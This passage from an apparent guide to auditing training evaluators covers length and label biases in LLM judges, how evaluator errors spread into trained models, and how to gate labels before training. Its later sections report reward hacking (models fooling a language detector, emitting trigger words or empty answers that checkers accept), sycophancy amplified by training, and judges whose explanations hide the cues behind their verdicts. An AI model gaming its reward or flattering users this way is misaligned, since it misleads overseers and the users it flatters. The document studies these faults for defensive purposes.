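3. Have people compare the two versions without knowing which is the edit, and drop any edit that changed the quality.
4. Ask the evaluator for a verdict on the edited pair, and for a second verdict on the original pair.
5. Count the verdicts that moved towards the lengthened response and the verdicts that moved away from it.

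Suppose 30 of 200 verdicts move towards the lengthened response and 10 move away. The net shift is 20 verdicts, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. An inconsistent evaluator would reverse some verdicts even without an edit, and the second verdicts on the original pairs show how many. Those reversals go in both directions, so they mostly cancel in the net shift.

The sample has to include some close pairs. If the invented grader with a weight of 0.9 on length chose a response 50% of the time, making that response one unit longer would raise the figure to 71%. If the grader already chose the response 95% of the time, the same edit would raise the figure only to 98%. In a sample of one-sided pairs, length would therefore seem to have almost no effect on the grader's choices.

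Human evaluators may notice an edit if they see both versions, so different people should judge each one, but the same LLM can judge both. The experiment is also worth running when a correlation suggests no bias, as with the negligible preference for length that Norman and colleagues measured in 21 judges.

### Edits that change more than the cue

Making a text longer without changing what it claims is hard. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad scientific sentences for their test of LLM judges. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something that wasn't in the evidence. For 67% of the first 46 edits, at least two of the three annotators thought the edit had changed how far the sentence went beyond its evidence. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected edits containing any of a fixed list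 of such phrases cut the share to 11%.

Even then, the annotators disagreed about what counts as padding. One thought that a more precise description changes the claim, as when "aerosols" becomes "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", and flagged 32 of the 46 new edits. The other two flagged almost none. Agreement on the study's two kinds of length edit was 0.69 and 0.40, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance, so they dropped both. The experiment therefore can't show how these judges respond to padding, which is one of the first things most auditors would want to know.

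Repeating material, as Zheng and colleagues did with their reworded lists, avoids this problem. But repetition makes an answer slightly worse, so a good judge should prefer the original rather than treat the two as equal.

The people who check the edits may also share the evaluator's fault. If they prefer long answers, they may judge the padded version better and discard the edits the test needs. Asking them a narrower question than which version is better helps. Chen and colleagues had annotators quote the words that went beyond the evidence, so that others could inspect each disagreement.

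Software can also spoil the edits. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of true and invented answers in Turkish and English. A limit on output length cut one model's invented answers to a few words, and these damaged items produced a 32-point difference between the languages. The difference was statistically robust, so a significance test would not have exposed the mistake. Reading a random sample of the items is a better safeguard.

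Computer code is easier to edit without changing whether it is correct, because comments don't affect what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed all the comments and asked eight LLM judges whether each program was correct. They then made six kinds of edit that didn't change the program's behavior. Four kinds added a comment that called the code correct, credited it to an expert, credited it to a beginner, or misdescribed the task. The other two gave the variables random names or added an unused function.

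Adding a comment that called the code correct made GPT-4o accept both correct and incorrect C++ programs more often. Its acceptance rate rose from 89.5% to 94.8% for correct programs and from 41.6% to 51.0% for incorrect ones. Overall accuracy fell only from about 74% to 72%, because the gain on correct programs offset much of the loss on incorrect ones. An auditor who compared only accuracy before and after the edit would have missed most of the effect.

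Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect on GPT-4o, which accepted 59.8% of the correct Java programs instead of 86.5%. Asking judges to write test cases before answering did not remove the biases. The judges were all older models, and current ones may do better. Marking a program down for a misleading comment is a fault if the label records whether the program works, but can be reasonable if it records how well someone wrote the code, because a wrong comment is then a defect.

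### When the rating scale runs out

A scale's upper or lower limit can also make scores look biased. Suppose a judge's scores average 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. A favourable cue can raise that average by at most 0.2, while an unfavourable one can lower it by much more. The judge would seem to respond more strongly to unfavourable cues, even if both kinds affected its assessment equally.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports this pattern in seven LLM judges. Unfavourable surface edits lowered their scores considerably, and favourable ones hardly raised them. The scores averaged about 8.5 before any edit, so the top of the scale could have kept them from rising. The researchers repeated the test with stricter instructions, which lowered the average to about 5.5. The pattern remained even though scores now had room to rise, so the limit was not the cause.

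An auditor can also check whether an effect persists in items that scored well below the maximum. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this after giving judges a previous score before they chose their own. The judges' scores tended to fall, and the falls at first seemed larger near the maximum of 5. But scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and task away from the maximum, and the average fall was 0.23 points.

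A Tobit model handles the limits statistically. It assumes that each score $y$ reflects an opinion $y^*$ that the scale cuts off at its lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$:

$$y = \min\big(U, \max(L, y^*)\big)$$

The Tobit model estimates how far the edit moved $y^*$, treating a score of 5 as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised what-if scenarios from an AI affect people's attitudes to policy issues, compared Tobit estimates with those from ordinary regression. The Tobit estimates were larger in the experiment where the treatment put 7 to 11 percentage points more people at the top of the scale. On an item that few people rated at the maximum, the two methods gave nearly the same result (0.13 and 0.12). Tobit estimates depend on an assumption about how opinions are distributed beyond the end of the scale, so it is safer to choose items with room to move in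 both directions.

A judge that avoids one end of a scale can make differences between responses harder to detect. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, had two LLM judges score the same responses. The second judge rarely gave a 0, so ordinary responses averaged 1.21 under that judge and 0.29 under the first, which left less room for worse responses to score higher. In one set of 24 comparisons with these ordinary responses, 22 were significant under the first judge and 12 under the second. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, so comparing their rankings would not have revealed the difference.

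### Invariance and sensitivity

All these edits test invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same when an edit leaves the quality unchanged. A judge that gives every response the same verdict has perfect invariance, since no edit of any kind can move it. The audit therefore also has to measure sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change when an edit changes the quality:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{quality unchanged}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{quality changed})$$

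The constant judge has $S=1$ and $R=0$. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have $S=0$ and $R=1$. Both judges are useless, but the average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for each, so Chen and colleagues recommend always reporting both numbers.

Some judges do give nearly constant marks. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), LLM judges gave every answer almost the same mark on six exam questions that came without published marking criteria. They also repeated their marks more closely on these questions than on any other group. No human marked the answers, so they may have been equally good, but the judges would repeat their marks just as closely if they couldn't tell the answers apart.

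To measure sensitivity, Chen and colleagues edited scientific sentences so that they claimed more than their evidence supported. Some edits widened what a claim covered, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made the claim more definite without widening it, for example by deleting "may". One family of language models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third supplied the judges. Three people annotated 478 edits, deciding whether each had changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence. The measurement used 342 of these edits, including 96 that left the correct verdict unchanged and 246 that changed it.

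A strict judge and a lenient one can differ in both invariance and sensitivity just because they use different cut-offs. The researchers therefore had each judge give a grade, then set its cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those cut-offs, mean invariance was 0.945 and mean sensitivity was 0.319. The table shows how often the verdict changed after each kind of edit, averaged over the seven judges.

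| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
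| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

Every judge detected wider coverage more often than greater certainty (38.3% versus 26.2% on average). Using such a judge to train a model to state its findings cautiously would therefore do little to make the model keep its hedges.

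Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 0.093. Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash tied for the highest invariance but had the two lowest sensitivities, so a test with only harmless edits would have ranked the least useful judges first.

The sensitivity of 0.319 may understate how often the judges responded to the edits, because a grade can fall without crossing the cut-off. The formula for $R$ also counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction, which would overstate their sensitivity. Noise is a smaller concern. Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, but its verdict changed after only 8% of the harmless edits, so inconsistency can explain little of its 56% sensitivity. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be more sensitive.

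The same pair of tests works on a judge's instructions. Suppose a safety judge decides whether a response breaks a written policy. Rewording the policy without changing what it forbids should leave every verdict unchanged, while removing one rule should change the verdicts on responses that broke only that rule. A judge that ignored the policy and applied its own idea of harm would pass the first test and fail the second.

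### The same text under a different author's name

Authorship is an easy cue to test because the auditor can change the label without changing the text. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions with answers from professionals and from GPT-4o, and labelled each answer as human-authored or AI-generated, sometimes falsely. Forty people without medical training each rated their trust in 12 answers on a five-point scale. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

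People gave answers labeled "human" an average trust rating of 3.80, compared with 3.67 for answers labeled "AI". Yet they rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62), whatever the label. Eye-tracking may help explain the label's effect, as people looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer's text more often when the label was "AI". A survey of 142 people by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had found the same preference for the human label.

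All eight LLM judges in the health study *Label Effects* also rated an answer higher under the human label, and for most of them the difference was statistically significant. But Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found almost no effect of such labels on three LLMs that rated the logic of comments on news stories. Two of the three, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges in the health study. The results probably differ because an author's identity is a plausible reason to trust medical advice but has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. A judge may therefore pass a label test when rating one quality and fail it when rating another.

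Nahar and colleagues found a large effect in 505 people, who rated comments for logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label and 3.35 with a label crediting a human, which narrowed the gap between them and the sound comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Ratings of the sound comments hardly changed. The label made people less sensitive to bad reasoning, and a test with only sound comments would not have shown this.

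The LLMs' steadiness didn't make them better graders in every respect. GPT-5.2 scored sound comments 0.7 points higher than fallacious ones, about half the difference people showed without labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, at about 1.2 points.

### Asking evaluators what they relied on

An annotator who reports balancing eight considerations may rely on only two, so asking evaluators to explain their verdicts is a risky way for an auditor to save work. Psychologists studying the lens model asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance, then compared the answers with the weights from a regression on the same judges' verdicts. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overstate how much they use minor cues and understate how much they depend on a few major ones.

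Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later suspected that the method made people look less self-aware than they are. They showed students the fitted policies of several judges and asked them to pick out their own, instead of asking them to state their weights. Many more students chose correctly than expected by chance, so people may recognise a policy that they can't put into numbers. Overlapping cues in the regressions may also explain some of the earlier mismatch.

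After the auditor fits a surrogate, asking annotators whether they recognise it can add useful evidence. If an annotator picks out "mostly length, a little correctness" as their own policy from among several others, the surrogate has probably captured something real about how they judge. Recognition can't replace the audit, because the auditor has to fit the surrogate first.

LLM judges can explain every verdict, and developers may be tempted to rely on those explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations mention cues that changed the verdict. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They followed each pair with an invented fact about each text, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The judges chose the better text and briefly explained why.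 The researchers then swapped the invented facts between the two texts and asked again.

The paper defines verdict shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but it reports a net figure. If a judge chose the first text 60% of the time when that text had the newer date and 30% when it had the older one, the reported shift is 30 points. Reversals in opposite directions cancel, so more than 30% of the verdicts may have changed. Cue acknowledgment is the share of all explanations that mention the label.

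| Label | Judge | Texts | Verdict shift, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer or older date | GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Newer or older date | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Newer or older date | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Newer or older date | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
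| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The judges' explanations were misleading in both directions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates that had changed many of their verdicts, while Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity when it had almost no effect. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have cleared the first two judges of using dates and suspected Qwen of a racial bias that its verdicts don't show.

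Qwen also mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations for factual answers but in very few for stories, although the date affected its verdicts about equally in both cases. These rates cover all explanations, so they don't show whether Qwen mentioned the date when it affected the verdict.

Some of these shifts are easier to defend than others. A scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, so a judge that believed the label had a reason to prefer the newer answer. That reason hardly applies to stories, where the average shift across all labels was larger (23 points against 18). Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so the smallest shifts may be due to chance, and all six judges are now old models. But these results give no sign that a judge's explanation of its verdict is a reliable record of what influenced it.

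### Grading against an official answer

Lin's exam study is the best evidence that some graders don't have these faults. Six configurations of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. They then marked every answer three times, using the official answers and marking criteria where these existed. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in marks, and differences in the graders' overall severity for 0.2%.

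Within a question, every judge gave longer answers higher marks, with median correlations between length and marks of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin concludes that the longer answers scored better because they covered more of what the examiners wanted. The comparison between models is evidence against a bias towards length, because Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but their average marks were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks).

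The judges also showed no sign of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues had found. Sonnet judges scored Sonnet's answers 0.003 higher than Luna's, while Luna judges scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 higher. Neither family therefore favoured its own answers when compared with the other family's judges.

The official answer seems to matter more than the detailed criteria. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer where there was one, and the judges' reliability stayed at about 0.88. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.63 and marks rose by 0.07. An official answer gives the judge something to check the response against, so the judge relies less on impressions of length or style.

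Lin compared answers from different models, but never compared an answer with a longer version of itself. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse than Luna's, a reward for length could have offset the difference. Eight of the 24 questions also had no official answer, and no human marked any of the responses. A direct test would pad each answer and have the judges mark both versions, with and without the official answer. If padding raised the marks only when the official answer was missing, supplying one would remedy the bias.

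## How evaluators' errors pass into trained models

The harm caused by a fault in an evaluator depends on how the fault affects training. Two label sets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different models, so a check that only limits the error rate may accept the more harmful set.

### Two evaluators who are wrong equally often

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about something they have misunderstood. Of the chatbot's answers, 60% are correct, 35% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but flatter the user by agreeing with them. Two evaluators compare pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. The erratic evaluator picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether it is plainly wrong or flattering. The flattered evaluator picks a plainly wrong answer 10% of the time and a flattering one 90% of the time. One pair in eight contains a flattering answer, so the flattered evaluator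 is also wrong on 20% of pairs (0.875 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.9).

As with the essay markers, collecting more verdicts averages out the erratic evaluator's mistakes but not the flattered evaluator's. With enough verdicts, a reward model trained on the erratic evaluator scores correct answers highest, while one trained on the flattered evaluator scores flattering answers highest, then correct ones, then plainly wrong ones.

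The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$N$, in which the chatbot writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows what the developer would get.

| Answers drawn | Erratic evaluator: correct | Flattered evaluator: correct | Flattered evaluator: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 19% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 44% | 56% |
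| 64 | nearly 100% | 4% | 96% |

Choosing from four answers helps with either evaluator. With the evaluator swayed by flattery, choosing from 16 is worse than not choosing at all, because 16 answers usually include a flattering one and the reward model always picks it.

### Experiments that add wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect training by adding them deliberately. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a small language model on the result to summarise posts or continue a dialogue. They then measured its win rate, which is how often its outputs beat those of the model they had started from. Another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when under 30% of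 the labels were wrong, and by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were wrong. Training still helped slightly at 45% and did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: uniform flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from a noisy estimate of quality. All three did similar harm, and they concluded that the rate of errors matters rather than the type. But none favoured a property of the text, so the experiment could not show what happens when an evaluator relies on a surface cue.

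In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in hh-rlhf either at random or in a way that favoured shorter responses, then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters directly on the pairs. With the original labels, the model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered that to 62.3%, while flipping 10% by length lowered it to 51.7%, which is close to guessing. With 40% flipped, accuracy was 57.0% for random flips and 52.0% for length-based flips, so flipping 10% by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random.

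The original labels probably gave a weak signal that was easy to overwhelm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of hh-rlhf's labels are already noisy, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Such preferences have no correct answers to check against, so some of that 39% may be honest disagreement.

Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from graded ratings. Shifting the ratings systematically, as a badly calibrated annotator might, hardly affected the models' accuracy. Random labels did more damage: accuracy on RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. A general shift, which resembles severity, probably does little harm because it doesn't favour anything a chatbot could learn to produce.

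The damage can also fail to show up in the usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs. When *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) added noise to preference training, this accuracy rose slightly for one version of the method and fell slightly for the other, but the win rate of the models' text fell for both.

### Why studies disagree about tolerance

In mathematics and coding, a program often grades the work by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running tests. Developers call training on such grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because researchers can establish the right answers, they can measure the effect of grading errors more precisely than with preferences. They have still reached opposite conclusions about that effect.

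*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluators' errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A different model collapsed at 30%. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced up to 30% of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and test results stayed close to those from clean data in most settings.

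Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the claim that a model can learn almost as well from reference answers that are all wrong as from correct ones. They rechecked the data behind the claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers was 9 points less accurate on the same mathematics test than one trained on clean data, and did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They also corrected human mistakes in 372 of 600 examples that pair a question with a database query. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

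These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, making 10% of the answers wrong lowered benchmark scores by only 1.5 points on average, which other researchers might well call robust. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds a reason why the same error rate can have different effects. Training rewards and reinforces a wrong reference answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise, the question is merely wasted.

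For purely random errors, there is a threshold. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a grader that accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the analysis, the outcome depends on

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When $J$ is positive, the model learns in the right direction at a speed proportional to $J$. At zero it drifts, and below zero it collapses. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.6, so it should slow training rather than misdirect it. Experiments roughly agree, although accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones at the same $J$, and if training is limited, the model may never make up the delay.

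This rule does not hold for errors that follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on long sums, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Random mistakes delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting every correct answer written in English also only caused a delay, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector.

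Checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word did far more harm. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a faultless checker, 64.3% with one that accepted anything containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted anything containing "python". A model that opens with "Certainly" can still solve the problem, but the models that learned to include "python" wrote something like code and made up its output.

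Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average of how much better or worse than usual the answers containing a trigger $t$ are, according to a faultless checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is answer $y$'s true reward compared with other answers to the same question. If the model already uses the trigger often and $C(t)$ is negative, training tends to collapse. If $C(t)$ is positive, accuracy tends to level off below what the model could reach. A rare trigger with a negative $C(t)$ usually disappears before the model can exploit it.

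The initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. Limiting the error rate is therefore sensible for random errors, but when errors depend on a surface cue, the auditor also has to know how easily a model can produce the cue and whether outputs that have it tend to be worse.

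### How training strengthens a cue

Researchers first documented this in detail for answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three preference sets. On WebGPT, a set of human preferences between answers to open-ended questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on a set of technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers.

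They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons against the starting model, while a model trained on the learned reward won 58%. LLM annotators judged these comparisons and may themselves have favoured longer answers.

The human labels in WebGPT favoured longer answers only slightly, but the scores of the reward model trained on them had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little from the original labels except length.

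Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to increase one cue, then compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges with the majority choice of three people. The models' choices conflicted with the people's in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a cue correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and at +0.36 with those of a reward model.

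The reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset. When only one response in a pair from that dataset used jargon, annotators preferred it only 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the jargon tests. Further training on pairs where the biased version was rejected reduced the models' bias toward jargon and vagueness, which is evidence that the labels contribute to the problem.

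Reward models favored lists and sycophantic responses about as much as people did. LLM judges, however, chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who replaced human annotators with these judges would introduce a bias toward sycophancy that the people didn't have.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when such a bias spreads to the chatbot. In an idealised version of training, the probability of each answer $y$ changes from $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ to

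$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes for a high reward. If $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the user's mistake, then for a small $\beta$ that share changes by approximately

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

The bars denote average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them. Sycophancy therefore grows when agreement earns the higher average reward, and it grows fastest when the model is equally likely to agree or correct. If the model never agrees with the mistake, $p$ is zero and stays zero. With the flattered evaluator and $\beta = 1$, the share of flattering answers rises from 5% to 41% under the exact formula.

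Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored all of them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they applied best-of-$N$ selection to a model's ordinary answers, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those questions and fell on the others. A reward model that prefers corrections overall can therefore still make a chatbot more sycophantic on about a third of such questions.

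Training can also amplify a cue that auditors would be unlikely to list. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

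The habit spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of the creatures rose almost as fast, in relative terms, without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Some of the models' outputs then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so removing the reward came too late for that model.

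### When the score rises and quality falls

In the flattered evaluator's column, the share of correct answers rises to 80% and then falls to 4%, which is an example of over-optimisation. A high score can mean that an output is good or that the evaluator overrates it. Early in training, a model can improve its score by writing better answers. As it runs out of easy improvements, more of the remaining gains come from outputs that the evaluator overrates, so the model shifts towards the outputs it overrates most.

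*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with real judges. Researchers trained models against small LLM judges and had a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, score the same outputs. All the models eventually earned very high scores from the judge that trained them. When that judge did not reason before its verdict, the larger judge's scores fell very low. Models trained with judges that reasoned first were better at their peak, but they also got worse as training continued.

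Some of the outputs that judges accept are absurd. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers containing a phrase that sounds like the start of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

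A model doesn't exploit every weakness. Gupta and Joshi also cite a set of programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Training on these tests inflated the reward but did not lower accuracy on other problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. Other researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known weaknesses models exploit when trained against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

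### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no results from training without the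 new reward, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but one measure in that trial was the same kind of thumbs rating that the new reward used. If users rate agreeable answers highly, the trial would have favoured the update for the same reason the new reward did. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions.

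Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to those checks, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial and to collect feedback in a way that gives more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What happens to the evaluator's error rate

Training changes the outputs that an evaluator has to judge, so its error rate can change even if the evaluator does not. The flattered evaluator was wrong on 20% of the original pairs. Suppose the developer now uses best-of-four, which raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 80%, and an auditor draws new pairs from the selected answers. Most of the remaining wrong answers are flattering, so the evaluator is wrong on about 84% of the pairs that contain one correct answer, which makes it useless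 for improving the chatbot further.

Real graders can deteriorate in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. That comparison used different models rather than one model during training, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured the effect directly in training with reference answers. Another study did follow training, using medical answers. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

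An audit of the original outputs gives little information about how an evaluator will judge the trained model's outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring, at the start and end of training, how often the evaluator accepts the model's wrong answers and rejects its right ones.

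## Deciding which labels may be used for training

After the audit, a developer knows how consistent each evaluator is, which cues predict its verdicts, and which cues change its verdicts in an experiment. The developer must then decide whether to use, repair or discard the labels. A gate is a rule for making that decision, written before the results come in. A rule written afterwards is worth little, because someone who has already paid for 10,000 labels can usually find a reason to keep them.

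### No accepted threshold

There is no agreed threshold above which labels are good enough to train on. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no universal standard for how well an LLM must match human labels before it can replace the annotators. Organisations that score exam essays by machine have rules of thumb, such as a minimum kappa between machine and human marks, but Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes that it remains unclear what level is enough in practice. Uto therefore estimates the highest agreement that each set of essays allows, given the errors in its human marks. This ceiling shows how much machine scoring could still improve, but not whether its remaining errors matter.

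A developer therefore has to base thresholds on the intended use. The experiments with deliberately wrong labels suggest setting at least two: a fairly loose limit on the total error rate, because training tolerates many random errors, and a much tighter limit on how far the errors favour any one surface cue.

### Writing the gate

1. State what the labels should record and which model they will train.
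2. Choose the measurements and a threshold for each. These should include the share of labels that experts overturn and the net shift in verdicts when an edit changes only a surface cue.
3. Decide what to do with uncertain results. A sensible default is that labels pass only if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer collects more checks.
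4. Choose the unit for each decision, from a single item to the whole label set.
5. Attach an action to each possible result.
6. Date the document and give a copy to someone who has no stake in the labels.

The table gives an example of a fault at each level and a reasonable response to it.

| Unit | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Three annotators give three different answers | Exclude the pair, or record the split |
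| Kind of item | Voters prefer unsafe answers to refusals | Relabel pairs of that kind |
| Evaluator | An LLM judge recognises correct answers but gives correctness too little weight | Reweight its judgements |
| Judge version | A new version marks much more harshly than the old one | Keep the two versions' scores apart |
| Whole set | Word counts predict the labels almost as well as people do | Collect new pairs |

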